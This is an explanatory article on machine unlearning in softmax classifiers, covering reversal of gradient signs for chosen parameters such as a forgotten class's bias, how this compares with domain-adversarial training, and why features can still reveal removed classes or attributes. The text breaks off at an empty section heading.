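# Reversing gradient signs for selected parameters when a classifier unlearns a class

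## How does a softmax classifier learn a class, and what would unlearning it mean?

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining from scratch. In class unlearning, the chosen data are all the examples of one class. For instance, a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object should no longer recognise one kind after unlearning it, but should sort the other nine as well as before.

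A softmax classifier learns by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient gives the direction in which each parameter would raise that loss. Training moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Some unlearning methods reverse the gradient's sign, so parameters move in the direction that raises the loss. Full gradient ascent does this for every trained parameter, while selective sign reversal does it for only a few, such as a single parameter attached to the class to be forgotten.

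### From an image to a probability

A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers called the feature vector, φ(x). The classification head, which is the final linear layer, turns the feature vector into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. For class k the logit is

z_k = w_k·φ(x) + b_k

where w_k is the weight vector of class k and b_k is a single number, its bias. The product w_k·φ(x) depends on the picture. The bias does not: it adds the same amount to the logit of class k whatever the picture shows. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, the preprint with the most direct test of selective sign reversal, describe it as a baseline preference for the class.

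The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

All of these are positive and they sum to one. The model predicts the class with the largest.

Adding the same amount a to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(a) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of two probabilities is p_j / p_k = exp(z_j − z_k). For example, lowering one class's logit by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising every other logit by 2.

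The usual loss for a training example whose true class is y is the cross-entropy, −log p_y. At p_y = 0.70 it is about 0.36. The loss shrinks to zero as p_y approaches one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

### The ordinary training step

Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The first term contributes −1 when k is the true class and 0 otherwise, so the gradient is p_y − 1 on the true class's logit and p_k on every other logit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this gradient as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened.

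These gradients sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one and one is subtracted for the true class. In *The Z-loss*, De Brébisson and Vincent (2016) interpret this as competition between the logits, where the upward push on the true class's logit equals the total downward push on the others. The zero sum also follows from the shift property. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

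The logit z_k includes the bias b_k with a coefficient of one, so the gradient on the bias equals the gradient on the logit. For example, suppose a classifier assigns four classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the first is the true class. We update only the biases, taking one step with a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient to give the size of the step) of 1.

| Class | Probability before | Gradient | Change in bias | Probability after |
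|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.016 |

The probability of the true class rises to about 0.79. Class 2, the most probable wrong class, loses the most, about a third of its probability, while class 4 loses less than a fifth. A second step on the same example would be smaller, because the gradient on the true class has shrunk in size from 0.30 to about 0.21. At p_y = 0.99 it would be 0.01, so ordinary training slows down by itself as the true class becomes more probable.

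The four bias changes in the table also sum to zero. This holds at every step of plain gradient descent, so the sum of the biases stays constant throughout training. In practice, weight decay (a steady pull of parameters towards zero) and optimisers that rescale each parameter's step separately change this sum, but the basic direction of the push stays the same.

Training also changes each class's weight vector. The gradient on w_k is the bias gradient multiplied by φ(x), so a step adds a multiple of the example's feature vector to the true class's weights and subtracts smaller multiples from the other classes' weights. How much this changes the logits of another picture depends on how similar the two feature vectors are. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with the bias, which affects all inputs equally. Training changes the feature extractor too, pushing φ(x) towards w_y and away from the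 probability-weighted average of all the weight vectors. Over many examples, this moves the features of same-class pictures closer together and away from those of other classes. After training, a class has a bias, a weight vector and a region of feature space, and an unlearning method may change any of these without changing the others.

### The standard for unlearning

Class unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, which holds every example of the class to be forgotten, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The reference point is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set only. Approximate methods are used because retraining takes a lot of compute. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses the standard formulation, in which an approximate method searches for parameters that make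 the model behave like the retrained model on the forgotten class and still work on the retain set.

The demand for unlearning came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data erased. Li, Zhou and colleagues note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), that deleting records from a database does little about a model that has already learned patterns from them. They add that developers may also want to repair a model after discovering that some of its training data were mislabelled, out of date or planted by an attacker. More recently, researchers have tried to remove hazardous capabilities from models, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

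A formal definition has to allow for chance, because two training runs on identical data, with different random seeds, end in different parameters. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the established version, which borrows from differential privacy. Retraining produces a probability distribution over models, and so does the unlearning method. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

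Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. At ε = δ = 0 the distributions are identical. Checking this for a deep network means estimating the distance between two distributions over millions of parameters, so most experiments report something cheaper: accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set, and the time the method took.

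### Three aims that come apart

People who say a model has unlearned a class may mean that it no longer predicts the class, that it resembles the retrained model, or that the information is gone from the network. Much of the dispute over whether a given method works arises because people switch between these meanings.

Stopping the predictions is easy. Zheng and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They subtracted 15 from one class's bias and left every other parameter alone. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 93.20% to zero. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, since fewer retained pictures could be misclassified as the forgotten class. By the ratio formula above, the subtraction divides the forgotten class's odds against each other class by e^15, about 3.3 million. The pictures'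 feature vectors do not change. Zheng and colleagues call the operation BiasShift and offer it as a diagnostic, because if BiasShift passes a test, that test cannot detect whether anything beyond the output has changed.

Resembling the retrained model is a different goal, and in general it does not require wrong answers on the forget set. If the forget set holds two pictures of circles and the retain set holds many more, the retrained model will still recognise the two, because it learned circles from the others. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" only for removing the whole concept they represent. Untraining and unlearning coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as in class unlearning.

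If a retrained model keeps an output for the missing class c, it learns not to predict c. Because c never appears as a true label, the gradient on b_c is always p_c, which is positive, so every step lowers the bias. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues found that retraining without three classes left the biases for those classes well below those of the other seven. A low bias for the forgotten class is therefore partly what retraining, the standard for unlearning, produces without reversing any gradients.

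Whether an unlearned model resembles a retrained one also depends on what is compared. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) aims to match the model's outputs on arbitrary inputs, rather than its loss or parameters. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that even a perfect match of outputs on the training data does not determine the features. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the head's weight vectors. When the feature vector has more entries than there are classes, some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0. Adding v to the retrained model's feature vector for every forget example leaves all the logits unchanged, but it moves those examples in feature space, and a new linear classifier can pick up the shift. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. Whether real methods produce anything like it has to be measured.

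Yong and colleagues tested what information a network's features still hold after unlearning by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen features. They trained the probe on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the forgotten one, with the original labels. They also compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that reaches 1 when two networks arrange the same examples in the same pattern. Among the methods they tested, SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. SSD shrinks parameters that matter especially for the forget set. UNSIR damages the model with synthetic noise and then repairs it on retained data. POUR-P projects the forgotten class's direction out of the feature vector.

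| Model | Forget accuracy, own head | Forget accuracy, linear probe | Retain accuracy, own head | CKA with retrained models, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 45.14% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 46.02% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 70.24% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| UNSIR | 0.00% | 54.18% | 27.55% | 0.017 |
| POUR-P | 0.00% | 83.38% | 98.36% | 0.627 |

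All four methods score a perfect zero in the first column, but UNSIR does so by ruining the model. POUR-P's features are the most like a retrained model's, yet the probe also recovers the forgotten class from them most often. SCRUB nearly matches the retrained model on the probe, but its features are less like the retrained model's than the original network's are, even though the original had unlearned nothing. Beyond the outputs, then, how close a method comes to the retrained model depends on the measure used. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) likewise found classes that had disappeared from the outputs but remained in the hidden features.

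Some of the retrained model's own 45% may come from pretraining, because Yong and colleagues initialised these CIFAR-10 networks with weights from 30 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 models trained only on the remaining classes, and a linear probe still identified 75.50% of the forgotten classes' test pictures, against 4.61% with a randomly initialised network. Across their settings, the more accurate the original model was on the remaining classes, the more the probe recovered from its retrained counterpart.

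The likely reason is that features which separate ninety-odd kinds of object well also separate a kind that was not in the training data. A network that has learned to detect fur, wheels and wings in other pictures has most of the features needed to tell a new animal from a new vehicle. The probe adds the missing label, which it has to learn from its own labelled examples.

Retraining, the usual gold standard, therefore removes the influence of the data but can leave the class recognisable. That may be enough for someone who wants their records to have no further effect on a model. It is not enough in a case described by Cai and colleagues, in which a face-recognition service deletes a person on request but keeps releasing face features, and a customer with a few photographs of that person trains a new classifier to recognise them again. An unlearning method for that service would have to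 do better than retraining, and lowering a bias in the head would leave the released features unchanged.

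## What exactly is reversed, and for which parameters?

The choice of which gradients to reverse determines whether unlearning changes only a bias or also the features. "Reversing the gradient" can mean flipping the sign of the gradient for the whole loss, for every parameter before one point in the network, or for a few chosen parameters. A method must also specify which training examples the reversal applies to.

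### Where the sign changes

Write θ for the list of trained parameters, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. An ordinary training step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Full gradient ascent takes the loss on the forget set, L_f, and adds its gradient instead of subtracting it:

θ ← θ + η∇L_f(θ)

*UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in generative models, writes this as a loop that draws a batch of forget examples, averages their gradients, adds η times the average, and repeats for a preset number of steps.

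A gradient reversal layer changes the sign at one point inside the network. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced it to train features that do not reveal which of two data collections a picture came from. The layer passes values forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Suppose the loss reaches the earlier parameters only through this layer. Then the parameters before and after it follow

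θ_before ← θ_before + ηλ ∂L/∂θ_before

θ_after ← θ_after − η ∂L/∂θ_after

so the position of the layer determines which parameters climb. Ganin and Lempitsky's network also has a second loss, for ordinary classification, which reaches the features by another route. Their feature extractor therefore descends on one loss while it ascends on the other.

Selective sign reversal computes the ordinary gradient everywhere and changes the sign for chosen parameters just before the step. Let S be a diagonal matrix with −1 for each reversed parameter and +1 for each of the others. Then

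θ ← θ − ηS∇L(θ)

Setting S = I gives ordinary training, and S = −I gives full gradient ascent. In the reversal stage of their two-stage method, Zheng and colleagues use −1 for the forgotten classes' biases and +1 for the rest of the classification head, and they freeze the feature extractor. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the reversal takes one extra line:

```python
for x, y in forget_batches:
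    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = cross_entropy(model(x), y)
    loss.backward()
    model.head.bias.grad[forgotten] *= -1   # the reversal
    optimizer.step()
```

PyTorch's optimisers also have a "maximize" option that reverses gradients, but it works on whole arrays of parameters. The ten biases of a CIFAR-10 head normally sit in one array, so reversing a single one means editing the gradient by hand. Selective reversal is also used in constrained optimisation. Cooper, a library for that field, at one time negated the gradients of one group of variables by hand, so that an optimiser built for descent made them ascend while the others descended. A proposal on the project's GitHub page was to use "maximize" for that group instead.

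A reversal layer on the forgotten class's logit z_c reverses the gradients of both the bias b_c and the weight vector w_c. It also changes the gradient that reaches the feature vector, which is the sum Σ_k g_k w_k, where g_k is the gradient on logit k. The layer changes the sign of only the forgotten class's term, so a trainable feature extractor would receive neither its ordinary gradient nor the exact opposite. Reversing the gradient of b_c after the backward pass leaves this sum unchanged. To reverse only the bias gradient, the layer would have to sit between b_c and the addition that forms the logit.

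*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general scheme. Each connection in the backward pass gets a weight that can vary between training examples. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it and a negative number reverses it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and used weights as low as −0.75 on words associated with trees and forests. The reversal applied to the model's original neurons in certain layers, while extra neurons learned the same words normally. The researchers then deleted the extra neurons. The entries of S can likewise be any negative number, which in effect gives the reversed parameters their own learning rate.

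Where a gradient is blocked can matter a lot. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared blocking gradients inside the network with blocking them at the parameters, using language models trained on Wikipedia and then stripped of biology knowledge. With blocking inside the network, the final loss was about the same as that of a model trained without the biology articles when it was a fifth of the way through training. That version also covered fewer layers, so position may not explain the whole gap, but Shilov and colleagues point to the side effect described above, in which blocking a gradient partway through the network changes what every earlier parameter receives.

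### Which examples it applies to

Most methods that ascend on the forget set also descend on the retain set. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, write the combined goal as minimising −L_f + λL_r, where L_r is the loss on the retain set and λ now sets how much retention counts. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes the same combination, under the name NegGrad+, as more stable in practice than ascent alone. The selective version of the step is

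θ ← θ − η(S∇L_f + λ∇L_r)

Zheng and colleagues run the two parts one after the other, with the reversal only in the forget stage.

Lin and colleagues also show that choosing which parameters to train is separate from choosing which to reverse. To remove one person from a face recogniser, they freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices. All the trained parameters follow the same combined objective, so this is full gradient ascent on a small part of the model, with a retain term. Selective reversal instead requires some parameters to ascend on a loss while others descend on it.

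An ordinary gradient step raises the forgotten class's bias on forget examples and lowers it on retain examples. Reversing the step therefore lowers the bias on forget examples, but a programmer who left the reversal on while training on the retain set would raise the bias of the class they meant to remove.

Forgetting several classes at once complicates this, because Zheng and colleagues' rule reverses the bias gradients of all the forgotten classes on every forget example. Suppose the classes to forget are cats, deer and dogs. On a picture of a cat, the rule lowers the cat bias but raises the deer and dog biases, because deer and dog are wrong answers for that picture. The three changes add up to −η(1 − p_cat − p_deer − p_dog), so the sum of the three biases still falls at every plain gradient step.

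### Operations that look similar

The earlier example had four classes with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. If the first class is now the one to forget, one step on a forget example with a learning rate of 1 changes the biases as follows.

| Operation | Class 1 (forgotten) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Full gradient ascent | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
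| Selective reversal, class 1 bias | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Zeroed gradient, class 1 bias | 0 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| signSGD | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong label (class 2) | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

signSGD replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, so every parameter moves in its ordinary direction by the same amount. Despite its name, it does not reverse any signs. *signSGD* (2018) presents the method as a way to compress the gradients that machines exchange during training. It is now also used to train models on single machines because, as *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (2025) explains, it avoids the memory that optimisers such as Adam use to store gradient statistics.

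Zeroing a gradient sets its entry in S to 0, whereas reversal sets it to −1. With zeroing, the forget example doesn't change the parameter, which prevents new learning from that example but doesn't remove what was already learned. Shilov and colleagues zero gradients during the original training so that the unwanted text changes only a small set of dedicated parameters, which they delete at the end.

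Training on wrong labels is ordinary descent on a different loss. Lin and colleagues draw each wrong label at random from the other classes, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives the true class no probability and spreads it evenly over the others. Training can settle towards that target, whereas gradient ascent has none. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly distinguishes random labels, which are meant to produce random guessing, from ascent, which encourages misclassification.

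Another approach trains a copy of the model on the forget set by ordinary descent, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. This reverses a finished change without calculating a gradient at the new weights. *The Unseen Threat* describes a related method that stores every update involving the forget set during the original training and later applies the exact opposite of each. Both methods end once they have subtracted a fixed total change, whereas gradient ascent calculates a new gradient after every step and can continue indefinitely.

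### Two players and one loss

Selective reversal divides the parameters into a group that raises the loss and a group that lowers it. Call the reversed parameters u and the others v. The updates are

u ← u + η ∂L/∂u

v ← v − η ∂L/∂v

This is a two-player zero-sum game, where u's gain is always v's loss. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) study the broader class of games in which each player follows the gradient of its own loss. They point out that the players' combined gradient is generally not the gradient of any single function.

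For selective reversal, second derivatives show why. If some function F had the gradient S∇L, its second derivatives would not depend on the order of differentiation, so the matrix of derivatives of S∇L would have to be symmetric. That matrix is SH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Sorting the parameters into u and v gives

H = [ A  B ; Bᵀ  D ]

SH = [ −A  −B ; Bᵀ  D ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. H is symmetric, but SH is symmetric only if B = 0, which means that changing the reversed parameters has no effect on the gradients of the others. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) states the general rule in both directions: a gradient always has a symmetric derivative matrix, and on a region without holes a smooth field with a symmetric matrix is always a gradient.

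In a softmax classifier, B is never zero because every bias affects every probability. For two different classes j and k, the second derivative of the loss with respect to b_j and b_k is −p_j p_k. In the four-class example, this is −0.14 for classes 1 and 2. Reversing the gradient sign for b_1 changes the entry in its row to +0.14, but the matching entry in the row of b_2 stays at −0.14, so no function F can exist.

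One exception is a loss that splits into separate parts, which makes B zero. Letcher and colleagues give the example of x² + y², where reversing the sign of y's gradient yields the gradient of x² − y². Another exception is when the reversed bias is the only parameter being trained. There is then no second player, and the step is plain descent on −L.

Zheng and colleagues also train the rest of the head, so neither exception covers their method. They write their reversed gradients as derivatives of an "effective objective", but the gradients cannot literally be derivatives of a single objective. This doesn't affect the algorithm, which needs only the update rule. Ganin and Lempitsky are more explicit about their own layer, calling it a "pseudo-function" defined by two incompatible equations.

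Without a single objective, a developer has no number that must fall as training proceeds. The forget loss might rise because the reversed bias is having the larger effect, or fall because the other parameters are. The parameters may also never converge. Letcher and colleagues show this with the loss xy, where x is updated to lower the loss and y to raise it. With very small steps, the pair circles the origin forever, and with larger steps it spirals outwards.

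### Why the forgotten bias has no resting point

Ganin and Lempitsky look for a saddle point, where neither side of the game can do better by changing only its own parameters. No such point exists for the bias of a single forgotten class when that bias is trained on forget data.

On a forget example, the first derivative of the loss with respect to b_c is p_c − 1, which is always negative, so reversal raises the loss by lowering the bias. The second derivative is p_c(1 − p_c), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in the bias. As the bias falls, the slope approaches −1 and each further unit of decrease adds about one unit of loss, so the loss has no maximum. Changes to the other parameters can shrink the bias's gradient by moving p_c towards one, but they cannot make it zero at finite values.

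Adding ordinary retain-set training does not create a stopping point, because retain examples also push the bias down. Reversing the bias gradient on the full dataset would create a point where the gradient is zero, which occurs when the average predicted probability of class c equals its share of the data. Ordinary training moves the bias towards this point, which minimises the loss. Reversal makes the bias climb the loss instead, so with the other parameters fixed, any small displacement from the point grows. The limit therefore has to be imposed separately, for example by fixing the number of steps. The speed at which the bias moves also varies, since the size of its gradient changes along the way.

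### Momentum and weight decay

Most optimisers do more than subtract the gradient. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a running total v of past gradients and steps along that total:

v ← μv + g

θ ← θ − ηv

Reversing g affects only the gradients added to the total from then on, and those already in it keep their old sign. Suppose the gradient g on a bias has been steady for a long time when a developer reverses it. With μ = 0.9, a common value, the total is 10g at the reversal, and after n steps it is 10g(2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1). The bias therefore keeps moving in the old direction for six more steps and takes about fourteen steps to return to where it was at the reversal.

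The same thing happens when a reversed stage ends. If the total has built up to its steady level, what remains lowers the bias by the equivalent of nine more full steps after the code stops reversing gradients. Starting each stage with a new optimiser avoids both problems. Zheng and colleagues do not report their momentum or weight-decay settings, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone whether leftover momentum affected the second stage.

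Whether a reversal affects weight decay depends on the order of operations. In the current documentation of PyTorch's *SGD*, the "maximize" option reverses the gradient before the optimiser adds weight decay, so the decay still pulls parameters towards zero. In an older version of the page, the reversal comes last, after weight decay has been added to the gradient, so the decay pushes parameters away from zero. Editing the gradient by hand, as in the code above, does not change the decay in either version.

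Decoupled weight decay, used by the optimiser AdamW, shrinks the parameter directly rather than through the gradient, so reversing the gradient cannot reverse it. Once the bias is below zero, the decay pulls it back toward zero. If the other parameters stay fixed, the bias settles where the decay balances the reversed gradient, at about −1/λ, where λ is now the decay coefficient. PyTorch's AdamW uses a default coefficient of 0.01, which puts the balance near −100. BiasShift needed a shift of only 15 on CIFAR-10, so the decay would stop the bias far too late to be useful.

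*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), a newer variant, applies decay only where the parameter has the same sign as the update that the optimiser subtracts. A negative bias that is still falling has the opposite sign to its update, so it gets no decay.

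## What did domain adaptation learn from reversing gradients?

The gradient reversal layer comes from research on domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled data of one kind and wants a classifier that works on another kind. For example, the developer can easily generate half a million labelled pictures of numbers by computer, but wants to read house numbers in street photographs that nobody has labelled. The labelled collection is the source domain and the unlabelled one is the target domain. A classifier trained only on the source often does badly on the target because it relies on features of the source, such as a plain background.

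Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, start from an older theorem that bounds the error on the target domain. Apart from terms that depend on sample size, the bound is the sum of three quantities: the error on the source domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains. Ordinary training lowers the source error. To lower the second quantity, the network needs features that do not reveal which domain a picture came from. The method does not lower the third, so matching the features does not help if no single classifier could do well on both domains.

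Two groups arrived at the idea in 2014. Ganin and Lempitsky built it into deep networks with the reversal layer, while *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) applied it to a network with one hidden layer. The 2015 article combines their work.

### One backward pass

The network has the usual feature extractor and a label classifier, which serves as the classification head. It also has a domain classifier, a small network that takes the feature vector φ(x) and outputs q, the probability that the picture came from the target domain. The reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. Half of each training batch comes from the source domain and half from the target domain.

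Suppose the domain classifier is a single layer that computes a score u·φ(x) + a and converts it into q with the logistic function. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score is q − 1 for a target picture and q for a source picture, as in a softmax classifier.

For a target picture with q = 0.9, the gradient on the score is −0.1. The domain classifier takes an ordinary step, which adds 0.1ηφ(x) to u and raises q. The gradient that flows back to the features is −0.1u. Ordinary descent would move φ(x) along u and make the picture easier to identify as a target picture. The reversal layer multiplies this gradient by −λ, so the feature extractor's update moves φ(x) against u. For a source picture with q = 0.2, the update moves φ(x) along u. The source and target features therefore move closer together in the direction that the domain classifier was using to separate them.

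The source picture also has a class label. The label loss sends its own gradient to the same features without any reversal, so the full update of the feature extractor is

θ_f ← θ_f − η(∂L_label/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ_f)

After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and uses the other two parts on target pictures.

At the start of training the domain classifier knows nothing, and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ gradually:

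λ_p = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. In the later article, Ganin and colleagues specify that the schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier learns at full strength from the first step, so it has learned something by the time its reversed gradient matters.

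The reversed gradient is weak when the domains are easy to tell apart. If q = 0.99 for a target picture, the gradient on the score has size 0.01, even though the features need to change a lot. Ganin and Lempitsky tried an alternative in which the feature extractor descends on the domain loss with the domain labels swapped. This increases the gradient for the same picture to 0.99, but they saw no significant improvement.

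### Results on digits and signs

The best-known test starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. The target, MNIST-M, blends the same kind of digits into patches of colour photographs. People can still read them easily, but a network trained on MNIST gets only about half of them right.

Ganin and colleagues compared domain-adversarial training with three baselines. The first was a network trained only on the source data. The second was a network trained on the target data with its true labels, which gives a practical upper limit on accuracy. The third was subspace alignment, an earlier method that learns a mapping between source and target features. They gave subspace alignment an advantage by choosing its main setting to maximise accuracy on the target test data.

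| Source → target | Source only | Subspace alignment | Reversal layer | Trained on target | Share of gap closed by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25% | 56.90% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → house numbers | 86.74% | 86.44% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 80% |
| House numbers → MNIST | 54.90% | 59.32% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → real traffic signs | 79.00% | 81.65% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46% |

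The article lists the share for MNIST-M as 52.9%, but its accuracies give 56%. In Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier paper, accuracy on MNIST-M rose by a similar amount, from 57.49% to 81.49%.

The method failed to adapt a network from MNIST to house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25% with or without it. House-number photographs vary far more than MNIST digits, and a network trained on MNIST produced features that strongly separated the two collections. Gains were small in predicting whether a product review was favourable. A shallow domain-adversarial network beat the ordinary one on nine of twelve pairs of product types, but by at most 2.2 percentage points.

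### What keeps the domain loss finite

A domain classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the features are. The best domain classifier therefore has a loss of at most log 2, and the reversed gradient cannot push the loss much above that as long as the domain classifier stays close to its best. At 0.69, the best single-layer domain classifier has u = 0. The gradient on the features is a multiple of u, so the features stop moving.

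This limit depends on the domain classifier continuing to learn. If a developer froze it, the feature extractor could keep moving φ(x) against a fixed u, and the loss could grow without limit.

Full gradient ascent on a forgotten label resembles the frozen case, because no other part of the model learns to counter the change. In Zheng and colleagues' method, the rest of the head does counter the falling bias, but only by learning to predict the forgotten class, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. *To forget is to preserve* (2026), a paper on unlearning in medical image segmentation, warns that unbounded ascent can drive a model to parameters that perform poorly on both the forget data and the retain data.

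Like domain adaptation, unlearning methods use an ordinary loss on the data the model should still handle well. Domain adaptation raises λ slowly because its domain classifier starts untrained. That reason applies less directly to class unlearning, where the head already recognises the forgotten class.

### Why the training is unstable

Domain-adversarial training aims for a finite solution but does not always reach it. In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analyse it as a game between the feature extractor, the label classifier and the domain classifier, each of which tries to lower its own loss. They look for a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its loss by making a small change on its own. This extends the idea of a saddle point to three players.

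Near such a point, the parameters move in a spiral. Its shape depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the update direction changes from place to place. For an eigenvalue a + ib, the real part a is negative and gives the speed of the pull towards the equilibrium, while b gives the speed of rotation around it. With infinitely small steps, the spiral leads inwards. A step of ordinary size follows a straight line instead of the curve, so it ends slightly too far out. One step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

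√((1 + ηa)² + η²b²)

which is below 1 only if η < −2a / (a² + b²). In ordinary training the matrix is symmetric, b is zero, and fairly large steps are safe. Once the gradient reversal introduces rotation, the largest safe learning rate shrinks roughly with the square of b.

Acuna and colleagues derive a nearly identical limit for fast rotation. In their example, the eigenvalues are about −3 ± 99i, so the learning rate has to stay below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its own formula gives.) Without the rotation, the limit would be about 0.67.

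Their remedy is to calculate each step more accurately. The simplest version, a second-order Runge–Kutta method, takes a trial step, calculates the gradients again at the new point, and then steps from the original point along the average of the old and new gradients. They tested it on VisDA-2017, where a network must adapt from synthetic renderings of objects to real photographs. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with a carefully tuned standard optimiser to 73.8%. With a stronger adaptation method, it rose from 72.9%, reached in 29,500 steps, to 76.4%, reached in 10,500. Each Runge–Kutta step needs two gradient calculations, but the shorter run still used fewer in total.

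The proof assumes that training starts near an equilibrium, which is hard to check in practice. It doesn't apply to reversing the gradient of a forgotten class's bias on forget data, because that bias has no equilibrium and keeps falling. A more accurate solver would only track the fall more closely.

Other researchers have reported the same difficulty. *BLIND* (2022) tried adversarial training as a baseline for removing bias from text classifiers and found it too unstable to use. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) notes that results can depend on the relative sizes of the feature extractor and domain classifier and on the schedule for λ. With a bad combination, the adapted model can do worse than one trained on source data alone.

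### A domain classifier at chance can miss a lot

Even when training is stable, the features may still contain domain information after the domain classifier's performance falls to chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. They trained a network to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary, a classifier attached through a reversal layer, to predict the writer's race, gender or age. (The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.) After training, they froze the features and trained a new classifier of the same design, the attacker, to predict the same attribute. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

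For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance, but the attacker still reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

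Adversarial training did remove some information, particularly about race. The effect on gender and age was only about two points.

The gap probably arises because the adversary and the features change together. The features only have to keep the current adversary from telling the two groups apart, whereas the attacker can train for as long as necessary on fixed features. A domain loss of log 2 can therefore mean either that the groups are indistinguishable or that the current adversary is poor.

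Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising λ, and attaching several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's score to 54.8% for sentiment and race, but with ten, the model could not learn the main task. At λ = 5, sentiment prediction also fell to chance. No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed the attribute completely. Attackers also did well above chance on the training data, which ruled out the explanation that the features were clean only there. They advise ignoring the adversary's own score and testing the finished features with a separately trained attacker.

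### Replies and later fixes

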